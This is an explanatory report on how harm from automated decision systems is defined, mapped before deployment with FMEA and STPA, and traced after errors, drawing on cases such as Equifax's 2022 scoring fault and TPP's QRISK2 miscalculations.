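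Straitouri and colleagues define harm as this change from right to wrong. Under their main assumption, it happens only when the expert would have been right and the list leaves out the right answer. Designers can therefore estimate the harm before anyone uses the system, from answers that experts gave without it. They count the harmful cases at each list length in a sample of past cases, and keep only the settings that stay under a chosen cap. As a margin for error, the method adds one to both the number of harmful cases and the total number of cases. With 1,000 past cases and a cap of 5%, it allows at most 49 harmful ones.

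The main assumption is that an expert who picks the right answer from a list would also pick it from a shorter list that still contains it. Nobody can test this directly, because that would require seeing the same expert choose from both lists in otherwise identical circumstances. Straitouri and colleagues offer a weaker version about average success rates. An experiment can check it, but it gives only a range for the harm, often a wide one. Both versions require past cases with reliable correct answers, and new cases that resemble them. They also treat every error as equally bad, which is a serious limitation in medicine.

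Straitouri and colleagues tested the method on people's attempts to sort distorted photographs into 16 categories. Every system that removed any options caused some harm. When they set the cap on average harm at 1%, the most accurate systems exceeded it, so a deployer would have to choose between more correct answers overall and fewer people made worse off. They acknowledge that, because the cap applies to the average, the remaining harm could fall mostly on one demographic group.

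*Human-AI Collaborative Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) takes a related approach in which the expert proposes a set of answers and the AI refines it. *Multi-Round Human-AI Collaboration with User-Specified Requirements* (Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues, 2026) extends this to conversations. Its algorithm loosens the standard for keeping the person's answers whenever it drops a correct one, and tightens it slightly otherwise. Over time, this keeps the error rate near its target without assumptions about how people behave or which cases arrive. For instance, with an adjustment size of 0.1, the error rate over 1,000 cases can exceed the target by at most 1.1 percentage points.

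In one experiment, 50 people counted shapes in cluttered images with the help of an AI that gave them a set of possible answers. Under one version of the algorithm, people who started with the right answer abandoned it 35.3% of the time when the AI's set omitted it, and 5.1% of the time otherwise. The AI may have omitted right answers more often on hard images, so the omissions may not explain the whole difference. But people assigned to a version with a looser cap on harm also abandoned right answers more often, which is better evidence that the omissions matter.

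The algorithm needs the true answer after every case. A shape-counting experiment can supply it, and a hospital sometimes can, but a lender never finds out whether a refused applicant would have repaid.

### Losses that would have happened anyway

An action can plainly cause a loss and still not count as harmful when the outcome is compared with a baseline. Suppose a hiring tool wrongly rejects a woman on Monday, but if it had passed her application on, a biased recruiter would have rejected her on Tuesday. She would not have the job either way, so the simple comparison shows no harm. Philosophers call this pre-emption, because one cause takes effect before another can.

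Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, deal with such cases by using a more refined definition of "cause", known as actual causation. An event caused an outcome if three conditions hold:

1. The event and the outcome both happened.
2. If the event had been different, the outcome would have been different too. In checking this, one may hold other facts fixed as they actually were.
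3. The cause contains nothing unnecessary.

Being allowed to hold facts fixed solves the hiring case. The recruiter never rejected the woman, because her application never arrived. If we hold that fact fixed and remove the tool's rejection, she gets the job, so the tool's rejection caused her loss.

Beckers and colleagues hold that an action harms someone only if it causes them a worse outcome and that outcome falls below a default level of utility, roughly what the person could reasonably expect. The default separates harming someone from failing to benefit them. For example, a diner who leaves no tip makes the waiter worse off than a diner who leaves one. Beckers and colleagues would call this harm in the United States, where waiters depend on tips, but not in European countries where nobody expects a tip.

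They add a stricter category of harm, which leaves out cases where the alternative would have been worse. Suppose a self-driving car will hit a stationary vehicle in eight seconds, and its driver needs ten to take over. The car steers into a safety fence and injures him, but a collision would have injured him more. By their definitions, the car harmed him but did not "strictly" harm him. The driver replies that he would have avoided both the fence and the vehicle if the car had alerted him. If the analysis includes an alert as an option, and he is right about his driving, the car did strictly harm him. A manufacturer can therefore make its system look less harmful by leaving a good option out of the analysis.

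Richens and colleagues can also handle pre-emption. In the hiring case, they would ignore the tool's effect on the recruiter and count only its direct effect on the woman. Beckers and colleagues object that this gives the analyst too much freedom to pick which effects to ignore. Richens and colleagues answer that using actual causation classifies too many cases as harm. In their counterexample, an officer does not try to rescue a drowning soldier, and an enemy sharpshooter kills the soldier. Had the officer tried, a different sharpshooter would have killed the soldier. But an analyst using actual causation can hold fixed that the second sharpshooter never fired. A rescue would then have saved the soldier, so the officer counts as having harmed him.

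Actual causation is the better definition when several people or systems contributed to one person's loss, as in the hiring case. But it requires checking many combinations of facts, so the formula of Richens and colleagues is more practical for adding up the harm to thousands of patients.

### Choosing the baseline

Both definitions depend on a choice that they do not make. For Richens and colleagues it is the default action, and for Beckers and colleagues the default level of utility. In the diagnosis example, suppose a specialist with enough time would have found the condition in 40 of the 60 patients whom the tool missed. The number harmed then depends on the comparison:

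| Baseline | Patients harmed by the tool's 60 misses |
|---|---:|
| Nobody reads the scan | 0 |
| The hospital's doctors, as before | 25 |
| A specialist with enough time | 40 |

(The zero assumes that a false all-clear does not lead anyone to ignore symptoms.) Beckers and colleagues describe a dispute of this kind, in which a patient dies because an automated system missed an operable tumour, and the family argues that a human would probably have found it. The hospital might reply that the system is more accurate than humans overall, so the only fair comparison is with other results the same policy could have produced. By that standard, the system could miss any number of tumours without harming anyone.

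The hospital's argument is a good defence of buying the system but a poor answer to the family, who are asking about one patient. Richens and colleagues point out that any action is harmless when compared with itself. Beckers and colleagues had criticised their approach on this point, using the example of a doctor who prescribes the standard medicine and sets off a rare allergic reaction. If the standard medicine is the default action, the formula gives zero harm. Richens and colleagues reply that the default action is only a point of comparison and need not be the right thing to do, so one can compare the medicine with no treatment instead.

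If the baseline is "no decision", a lender's refusal can never harm an applicant, because she leaves with what she had when she arrived. In the invented example of the lender, the $300,000 lost by wrongly refused applicants would no longer count as harm, leaving only the $60,000 lost by borrowers who should not have had a loan. Counting the refusals as harm means accepting that a qualified applicant is entitled to a correct decision, which is a moral or legal judgement that cannot be derived from the formula.

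The old process is the natural baseline for deciding whether to adopt a system, because it shows who gains and who loses from the change. It is less suitable for deciding who deserves a remedy. Under this baseline, errors that the old process would also have made do not count as harms, including the errors affecting the 35 patients whom both the doctors and the tool miss. The baseline also makes a new tool look less harmful in a hospital whose doctors were worse. For remedies, it is fairer to compare the output with a competent decision, although people will disagree about what competence requires.

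### Lost chances

Even with an agreed baseline, often nobody can say what would have happened to a particular person. Suppose a tool misses a cancer in 100 patients. 40 of them would have survived with a prompt diagnosis, but only 10 survived with the delay. At least 30 people died because of the delay, but no one can tell which of the 90 who died they were.

The formula deals with this by weighting each possible loss by its probability. If everyone who survived the delay would also have survived with a prompt diagnosis, then 30 of the 90 deaths were avoidable, and each patient who died has a harm of one third of a life. If the delay somehow saved a few people, perhaps by sparing them a dangerous operation, the share could be as high as 40 in 90, or 44%. A test that asks whether the delay "more likely than not" caused a given death would find no harm in any of the 90 cases, even though it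 certainly caused at least 30 of them. (What courts do with such cases is a matter of legal proof.)

Adding these fractions gives the right total number of deaths, but it treats a one-third chance of death for each of three people as equal to one certain death. Beckers and colleagues argue that summing harms weighted by probability is not always appropriate. A hospital could use the total to decide how much to spend on testing and still need a different rule for compensating families.

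### Two lenders and one faulty score

A wrong refusal may do little harm if the applicant can borrow elsewhere, which depends on whether other lenders make the same mistakes. Suppose two lenders each wrongly refuse 10% of creditworthy applicants. If their errors are unrelated, only 1% of creditworthy applicants are refused by both. If the lenders buy the same score and use the same cutoff, the full 10% are refused by both.

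Suppose two lenders both refuse an applicant who needed only one loan. An approval from either would have prevented her loss, so comparing what happened with what would have happened after an approval shows that each refusal caused it. The case is harder if she needed both loans, for instance a mortgage from one lender and a renovation loan from the other to buy a derelict house. Either refusal alone would have ended the purchase, so each lender can truthfully say that its own approval would have changed nothing. The same comparison then gives zero harm for both refusals, although she has lost the house.

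Holding facts fixed does not help here, because the other lender really did refuse. Under the definition used by Beckers and colleagues, the two refusals together are the cause, and each one is "part of a cause". *AUDITA* (2026), a method for auditing groups of AI agents, builds on a more direct legal test called the NESS test. Under this test, something is a cause if it was a necessary element of a set of conditions that was sufficient for the outcome. Each refusal passes, since it alone was enough to end the purchase.

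The faulty score caused the applicant's loss even on the simplest test, because with a correct score both lenders would have approved her and she would have the house. Checking each lender's refusal separately would miss this. None of these tests determines how the provider and the two lenders should share the cost. If she lost a $5,000 deposit, charging each lender the full amount would count her loss twice.

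## How can the harm be traced to people before a system is used?

The tests for whether a wrong output harmed someone start from an outcome. Before a landlord or a hospital uses a system, there is no outcome, so somebody has to work out which errors the system could make, who would act on them and who would lose. They can record the answers in a consequence map, which links each kind of wrong output to the actions it causes, the people affected and the size of their losses. Most of the entries come from two safety engineering methods. Failure mode and effects analysis starts with the ways a system can fail, and system-theoretic process analysis starts with the losses people could suffer.

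### Starting from the failure

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) takes a system or process apart and looks at how each piece could go wrong. Engineers have used it on the space shuttle and in US nuclear power plants. Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2022), in *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm*, describe the steps for people who work on machine learning:

1. List the system's functions, or the steps of the process.
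2. List the ways each one could fail, known as failure modes.
3. Describe the effect of each failure and score its severity from 1 to 10.
4. Find the cause and score how often it is likely to occur.
5. Find the controls that could catch the failure and score how hard it is to detect.
6. Multiply the three scores to get a "risk priority number", and deal with the highest numbers first.

Rismani and colleagues word the detection scale in reverse, with 10 for the failures most likely to be caught, which would push hidden failures down the list. *Towards Quality Management of Machine Learning Systems for Medical Applications* (2022) uses the standard scale for a model that finds lesions in cancer patients' scans. It gives one failure 3 for frequency, 8 for severity and 10 for lack of detectability, which multiply to 240 out of a possible 1,000. Such numbers are only good for rough ranking. The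 paper's frequency scale runs from under 0.01% to over 5%, a 500-fold range, so a failure that scores 6 is not simply twice as common as one that scores 3.

A bigger problem is that each failure gets one severity score, and the method does not specify whose loss to score. Rismani and colleagues interviewed 30 people who assess social and ethical risks at six companies. The interviewees wanted the analysis to identify the effect "on whom", and asked how far they should protect the company's interests rather than those of users or society.

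Suppose a tenant-screening company's software puts another person's eviction record in the report it sells to a landlord about an applicant. An analyst gives this failure 3 for frequency. The severity might be 2 for a landlord with other applicants waiting and 8 for the applicant. The detection score also depends on who reads the report. The landlord knows nothing about the applicant's past and would probably miss the error (9), whereas she would spot it at once if anyone showed her the report (2).

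The risk priority number is 54 with the landlord's two scores and 216 with the applicant's severity score. If the applicant sees the report before the landlord decides, her number drops to 48. A committee that compromised on a severity of 5 would get 135, which doesn't reflect the harm to either the landlord or the applicant.

### Starting from the loss

In system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), the analyst avoids some of this by first listing the stakeholders and what each of them values and could lose. The analyst then draws the control structure, a diagram of who or what directs each part of the system and what information they get back. The diagram can include software, staff, managers and regulators. Next, the analyst asks how each control action could be unsafe. Someone might fail to take it, take it when it isn't needed, or take it too early or too late. Finally, the analyst works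 out how these unsafe actions could lead to the listed losses.

At Kenwood High School, the safety staff cancelled the false gun alert within two minutes, but the principal acted on it anyway. A typical FMEA might list "software mistakes an object for a gun", name human review as the control, and score the failure as easy to catch. In an STPA, the cancellation is itself a control action, so the analyst has to ask what happens if it reaches some of the fifteen recipients late or not at all. A careful FMEA could find the same gap if the analyst had listed "everyone sees the cancellation" as a step. (It is also much easier to draw the right diagram after the event.)

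*From Silos to Systems* (2024) adapts STPA to AI and adds losses that are not physical or financial, namely the loss of justice, of privacy and of a sense of identity. It points out that stakeholders can value almost anything, and that not every loss of something they value is a problem. Somebody therefore has to choose which losses count, and STPA makes that choice visible without supplying a rule for making it.

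Rismani and colleagues' interviewees liked that STPA starts from losses, but found it less familiar than FMEA and harder to fit into how their companies worked. Some doubted that either method could handle a system with no fixed use, such as a large language model. Neither method is designed for deciding whether to build the system at all.

### Splitting up the expected loss

Both methods produce lists of possible harms. To compare them, a deployer needs some idea of their size. Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, split the expected loss from a decision into three parts:

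$$E[\text{Loss}] = P(F)\times P(H\mid F,A)\times E[S\mid H]$$

*P(F)* is the chance that the system fails. *P(H | F, A)* is the chance that a failure becomes harm at automation level *A*. This chance is higher when fewer people can step in. *E[S | H]* is the average size of the loss when harm occurs. Separating these terms is useful because a deployer can reduce the loss by catching more errors before anyone acts on them, even without improving the model.

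In an invented example, a lender's system processes 1,000 applications a month and fails on 3% of them. With little human oversight, 85% of the failures go uncaught, and each costs $50,000, for an expected loss of $1,275,000 a month. If human reviewers miss only 15% of the failures, the expected loss falls to $225,000. The review costs $100,000 a month, far less than the $1,050,000 it is expected to save.

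The $50,000 consists of regulatory fines, legal costs and damage to the lender's reputation. It doesn't include harm to the applicants, so if fewer of them complained, the same calculation would justify less review.

The formula also makes strong assumptions. It treats failure as the only source of harm, which excludes cases like the hypothetical cancer centre, where accurate predictions did the damage. It also assumes that the level of automation does not affect how often the system fails, although a deployer might test a fully automated system more carefully than one with a human reviewer. Srivastava and Sah make the middle term measurable by equating it with the chance that someone acts on the failed output, which overstates the harm when the person affected would have been refused anyway.

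Nothing in the mathematics prevents a separate calculation for each party. For party *i*, the expected loss is:

$$L_i = P(F)\times P(H_i\mid F,A)\times E[S_i\mid H_i]$$

The chance of failure is the same in every line because the parties are all exposed to the same wrong output, but the chance of being harmed by it and the size of the loss can be very different. The chance of failure may still vary between groups of decision subjects. For instance, software that matches court records by name will make more mistakes about people with common names.

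### A mistaken eviction record

Suppose the screening company's software matches eviction records to applicants by name and year of birth. A woman applies for a flat, and her report includes a namesake's eviction. The landlord refuses her. She disputes the record and the company corrects it two weeks later, but by then someone else has the flat. She pays more application fees and rents somewhere more expensive. If other landlords bought the same report in the meantime, they probably refused her too.

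Her partner and children lose the flat as well, although the report was not about them and nobody will write to them about it. If the software links people who share an address, the eviction could also appear on her partner's file.

The landlord has turned away a good tenant. This may cost nothing if other applicants are waiting, but where demand is weak the flat could stand empty for weeks. A second landlord could also lose if the software moved the eviction record instead of copying it. The namesake would then have a clean report, and that landlord might let a flat to her without knowing about the eviction.

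The namesake might gain from that, but she could also be harmed. A stranger has seen her eviction record, and the company may send the namesake's address and case details to the applicant during the dispute. A careless correction could merge the two files and put the applicant's debts on the namesake's report.

Each of these paths suggests a test that the company or the landlord could run before relying on the system:

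| Who could lose | How the loss happens | Test before use |
|---|---|---|
| Applicant | The software attaches a namesake's record | Run pairs of people with the same name and similar birth dates, and count wrong matches for common and rare names separately |
| Applicant | The landlord acts on the record | Give staff practice reports with a planted wrong record and a clue, such as an address where the applicant never lived, and count refusals |
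| Applicant | The correction comes too late | File a dispute and time how long the correction takes to reach every landlord who received the report |
| Household | One person's record affects everyone | Submit joint applications with one wrong record, and check whether it spreads to the partner's file |
| Another landlord | The record disappears from the namesake's file | Order the namesake's report as well, and check that the eviction is still there |
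| Namesake | The dispute exposes her details or merges the files | Read what the company sends the applicant, then run both reports again after the correction |

A test of the matching software's accuracy would cover only the first row, and perhaps the fifth.

To see how the losses divide, suppose the company sells 10,000 reports a year, and 50 of them include an eviction that belongs to the applicant's namesake. Landlords refuse 40 of these applicants, and 30 of those refused would have got the flat with a correct report. Eighteen of the 30 have a partner or children. In ten cases the landlord's flat stands empty for longer, and in five the exposure of the eviction causes the namesake real trouble.

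| Party | Chance that a wrong match harms them | Average loss when harmed | Expected loss per 10,000 reports |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Applicants | 60% | $3,000 | $90,000 |
| Their households | 36% | $1,500 | $27,000 |
| Landlords | 20% | $700 | $7,000 |
| Namesakes | 10% | $500 | $2,500 |
| All | | | $126,500 |

(The table leaves out the screening company, whose loss depends largely on who complains or sues, and the people who got the flats instead, whose gain reduces the total loss.)

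A single severity figure, the average loss of $2,530 per wrong match, doesn't show that landlords, who decide whether to buy the reports, bear less than 6% of the total loss. Suppose an extra identity check cost $2 per report and prevented every wrong match. It would cost $20,000 in total, almost three times what landlords lose but less than a sixth of what everyone loses combined.

Averages within a group can also mislead. The applicants' average loss of $3,000 might mean that 27 people lose $1,000 each while three lose $21,000 each because they become homeless. A map should therefore record the worst plausible loss as well as the average. Some losses are hard to price. The $500 for a namesake whose eviction becomes known is little more than a placeholder, and a description of what happened to her would be more informative.

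The middle column shows where a safeguard would help. The landlord's staff might catch few errors by reviewing the reports, because they do not know the applicants' histories. If applicants saw their reports before the landlord decided, and this led to timely corrections in four out of five cases, the number of applicants harmed would fall from 30 to six.

### Who gets to draw the map

A landlord or screening company drawing this map alone might well forget the namesake, who is not a customer of either. Participatory methods involve people from outside the organisation to catch such omissions.

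de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues (2026), in *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance*, studied Avola, software that applies written welfare rules and helps caseworkers in a Dutch city decide who is eligible for benefits. Eight people took part: four city employees, two from the municipal ombudsman, which mediates between citizens and the city, and two from civil society organisations. Six of them marked up a large printed map of the system, based mostly on the city's public register of algorithms. The researchers combined the six maps and used them for an STPA.

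Among the participants, civil society staff added complaint routes that were missing from the register, and asked whether the error reports sent to Avola's developer covered people's cases or only technical faults. City staff filled in the chain of political approval. Ombudsman staff added the fewest items, but one of them suggested that personal data might be out of date, which became the start of the main scenario. In this scenario, old data leads Avola to recommend a wrong refusal, and the caseworker trusts it because it seems only to apply the law. The citizen complains, but the city may treat the complaint as a one-off, so nobody sees a pattern.

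According to de Troya and colleagues, the register alone would not have revealed these hazards. Their study had no second team of experts for comparison, so it doesn't show whether the outsiders found more than such a team would have. The scenarios are also hypothetical, and no welfare claimants took part. The ombudsman staff had doubts about the exercise, and one observed that the link between citizen and caseworker was "the only human connection" on the map.

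For *ECHO*, Tantalaki, Vei and Vakali (2025) recruited far more people, 251 students at two European universities, but asked less of each. Most studied technical subjects. After an introductory lecture, each student read two short scenarios in which an AI system for diagnosis or hiring had one of five kinds of bias. The student then chose from a list up to two harms for a particular party, such as a patient, a marginalised group of applicants, a developer or the company. GPT-4 answered the same questions, and the researchers pooled its answers with the students'.

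Respondents' choices depended heavily on the party. For patients, they most often chose worse health and well-being under every kind of bias (47% to 80%). For job applicants, they usually chose a lost opportunity, and for companies the concern was losing good candidates. For developers, they often chose worse well-being, which the researchers interpret as psychological strain. This supports giving each party a separate line in the map, although respondents asked to think about a patient could be expected to think about health.

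The more detailed results are less convincing. Each scenario received only about 16 responses, and the researchers used a lenient statistical threshold. One association that met it was between unrepresentative hiring data and "technology-facilitated violence" against the developer. Only 12% of respondents, about two people, had chosen that harm, and the researchers acknowledge that some picked it for scenarios with no violence in them. They describe the results as perceptions, not objective classifications of harm. The method also starts from bias, so it has no obvious place for an ordinary mix-up between two people's files.

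### What the standards require

Under general standards for impact assessment, organisations should consider the people affected, but can largely choose their own method. ISO/IEC 42005, published in 2025, is voluntary guidance on assessing how an AI system could affect individuals, groups and society. The 2023 AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the US standards agency, is also voluntary. Under its "Map" function, an organisation describes the context in which it will use the system, then the likelihood and magnitude of impacts on individuals, communities, organisations and society. An organisation could follow either document and still combine everyone's losses into one rating.

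Article 27 of the EU's AI Act will bind only some deployers. According to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 27 AI Act Fundamental rights impact assessment for high-risk AI systems*, it covers public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and deployers of systems that assess creditworthiness or price life and health insurance. A private landlord who uses an AI tool to screen tenants would probably be exempt unless the tool counted as assessing creditworthiness.

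The European Commission's *Article 27* requires these deployers to identify the groups of people a high-risk system is likely to affect, and the specific risks of harm to them, before using it. They must also describe how humans will oversee the system and what they will do if the harm occurs. This is closer to a consequence map than anything companies have to tell their investors, but the article does not require deployers to consult the people affected, quantify their losses or run a test.

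It also does not apply yet. The original start date was 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. A law amending the Act postponed it to 2 December 2027, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas. Public authorities have a separate transition period until 2 August 2030, according to EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026), a joint paper by European digital rights and human rights groups.

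The amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also lets deployers refer to a data protection assessment, or copy in the relevant parts, where it already meets one of the obligations. The EU's AI Office must provide a questionnaire template, including through an automated tool. EDRi accepts that reusing the data protection assessment could avoid duplication, but fears that some deployers will cite it and skip the rest. In the eviction example, a data protection assessment might cover the namesake's privacy but not the effect on the applicant's children.

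### Do these methods predict harm?

Rismani and colleagues credit safety engineering with large reductions in accidents in fields such as aerospace. They also note that regulation and company organisation changed when other industries adopted these methods, so it is hard to say how much the methods contributed. There is even less evidence for AI. Several interviewees in the Rismani study would consider STPA only if they saw concrete evidence of how it worked and what it achieved. The later studies do not provide that evidence, because de Troya and colleagues constructed scenarios and Tantalaki and colleagues collected opinions. No published study seems to have compared a map of expected harms with the incidents that followed.

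Srivastava and Sah leave testing their formula to future work. They want data on more than 500 incidents, including at least 75 from systems with little automation, and on the number of deployments those incidents came from. The one real case they analyze is Knight Capital, a trading firm that lost $440 million in 45 minutes in 2012 after a faulty software release. They divide the loss by an assumed maximum exposure and an assumed automation level, and conclude that the chance of failure was about 98%. But a single failure cannot show how likely it was, and different assumptions would have given a different percentage.

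A better study would have several teams map the same systems before launch, some with FMEA, some with STPA and some with no set method. Researchers would later compare the maps with complaints, incident reports and reviews of past decisions. They would also need to count false alarms, because a long enough list of predicted harms will include almost any harm that occurs. If a deployer fixes the cause of a predicted harm, the prediction will look like a false alarm, so the study would have to record what each deployer changed because of the maps.

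Tests based on a map of how harm reaches people are easier to defend than the map's forecasts. A landlord may not know how many wrong tenant reports will arrive next year, but can find out within days whether staff would refuse an applicant over a false record planted as a test.

Critics expect assessments to become paperwork written by the party with the least to lose, and they have good grounds for concern. Vei and colleagues argue that most AI risk assessment focuses internally on compliance and liability for providers and deployers. de Troya and colleagues found that a Dutch city's public register recorded only that the city had carried out a fundamental rights assessment. When the researchers obtained the assessment, the answer to a question about error metrics was that errors were "so marginal that no number can be attached to it". Without a number, an ombudsman would struggle to show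 that wrong refusals formed a pattern.

De Troya and colleagues attribute the missing error metrics to a probable lack of expertise or resources, based on an interview with a member of the city's staff, so the city may not have been hiding anything. They also cite earlier research by Nieuwenhuizen, who called algorithm registers a "meaningful box-ticking exercise" because they push organisations to take stock of their systems and the risks. Because the form asked for error metrics, outsiders who read it could see that the city had not provided them.

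Assessments would be harder to reduce to paperwork if every line of the map included a test result, the number of cases tested and the name of whoever ran the test. A deployer could still choose easy cases, so people outside the organisation should choose some of the cases. For the screening company, a tenants' association could supply pairs of people who share a name and see the results. The company could probably afford this, but a small city council might need help paying for similar testing.

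## How are the people affected found after an error is discovered?

Some errors get past every test and come to light only after an organisation has used the system for weeks or years. The organisation then has to work back from the fault to the people it harmed. Such a look-back has six steps:

1. Establish when the fault began and ended.
2. Recover the system's inputs and outputs from that period.
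3. Run the inputs again through a corrected version.
4. Find the decisions that would have been different.
5. Contact the people those decisions were about.
6. Offer them a remedy.

People who drop out at one step seldom get back in later.

Two cases have detailed official records. In 2022, Equifax, one of the three nationwide US credit reporting agencies, sent lenders wrong credit scores for about three weeks. In 2016, TPP, which supplies patient record software to GP practices in England, discovered that its software had been miscalculating patients' risk of heart attack and stroke. Two other cases are useful for comparison. Wells Fargo, a US bank, wrongly refused to ease the terms of some struggling borrowers' mortgages because its software overstated a cost. Michigan's unemployment agency wrongly accused claimants of fraud through its automated software.

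None of these systems was generative AI. Credit scores and QRISK2, the heart-risk calculator in TPP's software, are based on statistical models, but the errors came from ordinary software that gave the models the wrong data, not from the models themselves. The Wells Fargo and Michigan systems mainly applied fixed rules.

### Dating the fault

Equifax had an exact start date for its error because a software change caused it. According to the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Consent Order* (2025), Equifax put "test code" on a server that calculated credit scores on March 17, 2022. The code used a fixed date instead of the current one to work out some details about borrowers, such as whether they had ever been 60 days late on a credit card. Scoring models then used those wrong details.

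According to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Assurance of Voluntary Compliance* (2024), a settlement with Equifax, the company began to investigate the fault behind its wrong scores on March 22, partly fixed it on April 6 and finished the fix on April 8. Equifax's public statements that August gave April 6 as the end date. A search for affected people that used that date could miss those who received a wrong score between April 6 and April 8.

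The QRISK2 fault was much older, with some problems dating from 2009. QRISK2 estimates a person's chance of a heart attack or stroke over the next ten years, and TPP's software could fill in the calculator from the patient's record. But some clinical codes were missing, and TPP made mistakes when translating others between coding systems, according to Digital Health's *QRisk2 in TPP “fixed” but up to 270,000 patients affected* (2016).

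Pulse's *Practices blocked from using CV risk tool on IT system following errors* reports that GPs had seen pop-up warnings about the calculator for months before TPP disabled it in May 2016. TPP acted on the instructions of the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), the UK regulator. GPs had been alerted to the scale of the problem on 29 April, but the first list covered only patients scored since October 2015. Pulse reported that practices received about 20 names each. By June the average was about 100 per practice, and the total was 260,000 to 270,000 patients in 2,600 practices. Most of the increase is probably because the later lists covered a longer period.

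The start of an error is even harder to date when a model gradually becomes less accurate because the people it assesses have changed. Somebody then has to decide how inaccurate the model must be to count as faulty. An organisation that will have to pay compensation has a reason to choose a late start date.

### Recovering and rerunning the scores

A faithful rerun needs the original input, the system version in use, the output and something to identify the person. Equifax had enough of these records to carry out an analysis in 2022. It compared the scores and underlying facts produced during the fault with simulated ones that corrected for it, according to the *Class Settlement Agreement and Release* (2026) in a lawsuit over the error.

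*In full*, a letter by Geddes that NHS England sent to GP practices, explained that TPP calculated the new scores from patients' most recent records. These scores were the right ones for deciding on treatment in 2016, but they could not show who had gone without treatment because of the fault. A man who scored 8% in 2010 and 12% in 2016 might have had a wrong score the first time, or his risk might have risen because he was six years older. Finding the patients who had missed treatment would have required a second calculation from the old data.

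That distinction was hard to draw for a small number of patients. They were taking statins, drugs that lower cholesterol, because their original score was above 10%, but their new score was below it. Since the statins had lowered their cholesterol, GPs could not tell from the new score whether they had needed treatment. NHS England advised GPs to explain the uncertainty and let these patients choose whether to stay on the drug or try stopping it. A dated cholesterol reading from before treatment would have helped, if the practice had one.

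A rerun also treats the corrected version as the baseline, so it cannot find errors that both versions make. Generative AI is harder to check because the same model can give different answers to the same question, so one changed answer proves little. The deployer would have to run both versions many times and compare how often each went wrong, which might be impossible if the provider had withdrawn the old model.

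Supply chains make errors harder to trace. Hopkins and colleagues point out that one AI system's output may become another's input or training data, and that different inputs can produce the same output. An investigator who starts from the final answer may therefore not be able to tell which component caused the mistake. If each company along the chain keeps dated copies of what it received and passed on, the investigator can at least check each company's records in turn.

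### From changed scores to changed decisions

A wrong score usually changes a decision by putting someone on the wrong side of a threshold. The thresholds for QRISK2 were public. NICE, which issues clinical guidance in England, recommended offering statins to people with a ten-year risk above 10% if lifestyle changes were ineffective or inappropriate. Until 2014, the threshold was 20%.

TPP used these thresholds to sort patients into four groups. The first priority was people not on statins whose score had risen from below 20% to 20% or more, along with some whose medical conditions put them at high risk anyway. The second was people not on statins whose score had risen from below 10% to between 10% and 20%. The third was people on statins whose score had dropped below 10%, and the fourth was people with untreated high blood pressure whose score had risen to 20% or more.

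To identify past harm, TPP would also have had to apply the threshold in force at the time. Suppose the calculator gave a patient 8% when the correct score was 15%. Neither score would have met the threshold for statins in 2013, but the correct one would have in 2015, when the same error could have left the patient without treatment.

Equifax could not do this step alone, because each lender sets its own cutoffs and may also consider an applicant's income, savings and debts. Some lenders had bought the underlying facts from Equifax and calculated their own scores. In August, Equifax (2022) said it was still working with its customers "to determine the actual impact to consumers".

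The available figures mostly count changed scores. Orrick's *Court grants preliminary approval of $100M FCRA class settlement* (2026) gives the broadest figure, approximately four million people covered by the lawsuit.

| What the figure counts | People | Source |
|---|---:|---|
| Any reported score or underlying fact that differed | About 4 million | Orrick |
| Scores at least 10 points too low | Over 600,000 | CFPB |
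| Scores at least 25 points too low | 139,000 | CFPB |
| Less favourable credit terms | Possibly thousands | CFPB |

Equifax gave a different figure in its early statements, saying that fewer than 300,000 people had scores that shifted by 25 points or more. That figure presumably included people whose scores were too high. They were unlikely to complain, but some may have taken on loans they could not afford.

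Focusing on the largest errors can miss many of the decisions that errors changed. An applicant whose score drops from 663 to 655 may lose a loan with a cutoff of 660, while one whose score drops from 790 to 750 may lose nothing. At least 461,000 people had scores that were 10 to 24 points too low, and 139,000 had larger errors. If the average error was 15 points in the first group and 35 in the second, and the chance of crossing a cutoff is proportional to the size of the error, the smaller errors would have changed about 1.4 times as many decisions as the larger ones.

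Equifax's calculation also left out some people. It estimated that 51,000 people seeking credit in Pennsylvania had scores that were too low, but it did not count "soft" inquiries, which do not appear on a person's credit report. The omission may have been minor, since adding soft inquiries in New York raised the count from about 76,000 to just over 77,000, according to National Mortgage News' *Equifax settles complaint of coding error impacting scores*.

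Lenders and insurers had to finish reviewing past decisions. Equifax sent them corrected scores and offered to reimburse them if they lowered a customer's interest rate or insurance premium. National Mortgage News reported that "dozens" of them compensated customers and claimed the money back, but we can't tell whether that is a large share without knowing how many had used the wrong scores. The Pennsylvania settlement kept the offer open for requests received by the end of 2024.

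This arrangement works best for people who got a loan on worse terms, because the lender knows who they are and can calculate what they overpaid. A refused applicant has no interest rate to adjust, so to help her the lender would have to search its old refusals, reconsider her application and perhaps offer a loan she no longer needed. Promising to reimburse the lender for rate reductions gives it no reason to do that work.

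Wells Fargo and Michigan's agency could work out which of their decisions had been wrong without depending on other organisations, because each had run the software, made the decisions and kept people's files.

### Reaching the people

English patients were comparatively easy to trace because each has an NHS number. If a patient had moved to another practice that used TPP's software, that practice took over the review. If the new practice used different software, the national health data agency sent it the patient's NHS number and both scores.

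The GPs still had to act on the lists. NHS England warned that about half of some 2,500 practices had not opened theirs, according to Pulse's *Half of practices haven’t begun reviews of incorrect QRISK scores*. The practices had not caused the error, but they were now responsible for contacting patients and for any review of their treatment. The GPs' representatives wanted TPP to pay for the extra work.

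TPP eventually paid for practices to review the affected patients. NHS England's *Enhanced service specification* (2017) offered practices £6.50 per affected patient from TPP's fund, which would have cost about £1.7 million if every practice had claimed for every patient. Practices that joined had until 31 May 2017 to review the records, tell patients about any change of plan and claim the money. By 31 October, they also had to declare that they had contacted the patients who needed a review and begun any necessary treatment. A practice that failed to sign this declaration could have to return the payment.

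That date was almost eighteen months after GPs received the first lists. Many practices had presumably seen their patients by then, since the specification noted that GPs had already reviewed many of them during other appointments. But joining the programme was voluntary, and £6.50 would pay for little of a doctor's time.

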